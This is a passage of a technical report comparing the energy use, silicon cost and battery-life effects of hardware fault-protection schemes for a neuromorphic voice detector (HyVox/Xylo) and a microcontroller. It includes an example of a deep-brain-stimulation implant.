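| Protection on both devices | HyVox | Microcontroller | Microcontroller relative to HyVox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 mJ | 22.16 mJ | 2.6 |
| 12 µW of constant draw | 8.57 mJ | 22.20 mJ | 2.6 |
| Every window processed twice | 10.2 mJ | 44.2 mJ | 4.3 |
| Three copies of everything | 25.6 mJ | 66.5 mJ | 2.6 |

Processing a window twice doubles dynamic energy, on which HyVox performs best, but doesn't change idle power. HyVox has time for a second pass because two passes take 1.9 seconds of every three. BC-ResNet-1 would need 3.3 seconds for two passes, so the microcontroller would have to run faster. Safety checks in software on the microcontroller also use more energy than checks in dedicated hardware. Calculating an authentication tag over BC-ResNet-1's 7,000 weights would take about 0.2 millijoules, compared with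 about a microjoule for a hardware scan of Xylo's larger memory. A microcontroller with its own cryptographic hardware would avoid most of this extra energy use.

The argument is weaker when the microcontroller has protection that the neuromorphic chip can't easily get. A buyer can choose a microcontroller with lockstep cores, but no add-on chip can put error correction into Xylo's existing weight memory or compare its neuron circuits cycle by cycle. To get similar coverage, the designer may have to add a second Xylo, which reduces the ratio to 1.3 against the microcontroller in the table, before counting what lockstep cores would add to the microcontroller's figure.

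HyVox also has more parts that can fail, because it uses two processors and a link between them instead of a single microcontroller. Each extra part needs its own test, even if the test uses little energy.

### Chips that draw tens of microwatts

A difference in overhead that hardly matters in HyVox can decide which of two chips is more efficient when their power budgets are smaller. Suppose POLYN's voice detector, which draws 34 microwatts without protection, competes with a chip that draws 40 microwatts with equivalent protection built in. Adding the light package raises POLYN's total to 46 microwatts, so the rival uses less power.

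Larger devices have the same problem if they are idle most of the time. Suppose a household talks for one hour a day, and HyVox processes 1,200 windows. If everything stays powered all day, HyVox uses about 201 joules and the microcontroller 31, because HyVox idles at 2.30 milliwatts for the other 23 hours. The microcontroller uses less energy with or without protection.

A voice detector that wakes the rest of the device only when someone speaks can reverse this. If the detector draws 34 microwatts, Xylo is switched off during silence and its host sleeps at 0.05 milliwatts, HyVox uses about 17 joules a day, while a microcontroller with the same detector uses about 34 joules.

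HyVox again draws less power, but its advantage averages only 0.19 milliwatts over the day, compared with 4.5 milliwatts in continuous use. If the light package runs all day, it adds 6% instead of 0.4%. A fallback microcontroller that is awake 1% of the time would average 0.18 milliwatts, nearly the whole advantage. In a device like this, the safety circuits should sleep whenever the chip they protect does, except for those that guard the voice detector and the wake-up.

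### The whole device

A microphone, a radio or a motor uses the same energy with either processor. Adding such a load to both sides brings the ratio closer to one but doesn't change the 4.5-milliwatt margin. The table's figures are for one decision every three seconds.

| Shared load | HyVox device | Microcontroller device | Ratio | Added by the light package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 mJ | 22.16 mJ | 2.6 | 0.4% |
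| Microphone and one radio message per decision | 9.2 mJ | 22.9 mJ | 2.5 | 0.4% |
| 10 mW of other electronics | 38.5 mJ | 52.2 mJ | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 1 W of motors | 3,009 mJ | 3,022 mJ | 1.005 | 0.001% |

A small robot whose motors draw a watt has enough power for almost any protection in this report, including three copies of the chip. But it gains almost nothing from a neuromorphic chip's low power, since switching to a microcontroller would shorten its battery life by less than half a percent.

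An implant is at the other extreme. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* gives a projected power budget in which the Xylo controller draws 0.52 milliwatts and the stimulator draws 0.05. At that rate, a five-watt-hour battery would last about a year. The budget leaves out sensing and external communication, so a real implant would run for less time.

Adding 12 microwatts to this implant would shorten its battery life by about a week. A second controller running continuously would cut battery life from a year to a little over six months, and replacing the non-rechargeable battery requires surgery. A duplicate that stays off until the first controller fails would be much easier to justify.

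Implant designers may be able to save more power in the stimulator than in the safety circuits. The team trained its controller to use as little stimulation as possible, which in the projection reduces the stimulator's draw from 0.32 to 0.05 milliwatts. That saving would be 22 times the power drawn by the light package. The controller was trained in a simulation of a rat's brain, so the saving in patients could be different.

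### What the silicon costs

Extra area raises the price of a chip because fewer copies fit on each wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made. Suppose a finished 28 nm wafer 300 millimetres across costs \$3,000. About 10,600 chips of Xylo's size, 6.5 mm², fit on it, so each costs 28 cents. Error-correcting memory that takes up another 0.05 mm² would add about a fifth of a cent. Putting three copies of the whole chip on one piece of silicon would add 58 cents, or somewhat more once defects are counted, because a larger chip is more likely to contain one.

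These amounts are small compared with the cost of designing and certifying a protected chip. If that takes an extra million dollars, it adds 10 cents to each of ten million devices but \$10 to each of 100,000. The maker of a new neuromorphic chip with few customers can't spread this cost over as many devices as the maker of a microcontroller that sells in large numbers to many industries. It therefore has a financial reason to leave the protection to the customer, even when the circuits take up almost no area.

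Unlike on-chip protection, a separate watchdog or fallback microcontroller needs no new chip design, but the manufacturer has to buy and mount one for every device. It also takes up board space, which is scarce in an earbud or an implant.

### Reasons other than energy

Speed can justify the hardware even where the energy saving is small. HyVox finishes a window 42% sooner than the fastest ordinary network on the microcontroller. The device can respond 0.7 seconds earlier and has two of every three seconds free for self-tests. This speed advantage doesn't hold against more powerful processors. In the brain-stimulation study, an inference took 315 milliseconds on Xylo and less than 1 millisecond on the Jetson.

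A spiking network may also suit a particular task better. In the same study, only the spiking controller learned to adjust the stimulation as symptoms came and went. One ordinary network learned to stop stimulating almost entirely, and the other kept every setting at its maximum. This evidence is weak, because the comparison was a single 50-second simulation and either ordinary network might have done better with different training. But if the same result were found in patients, it would be a better reason to choose the spiking controller than its energy use, and a few extra microwatts for safety circuits would hardly affect the choice.

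Heat is a further reason in an implant, which must not warm the surrounding tissue by more than about 2 °C. The team puts the limit for an always-on controller at less than a milliwatt. A microcontroller that draws 13.3 milliwatts would have to sleep at least 93% of the time to meet that limit. Xylo draws 0.52 milliwatts, which leaves enough power for the light package and a fallback microcontroller that is awake up to 3% of the time, but not for a second Xylo running alongside the first.
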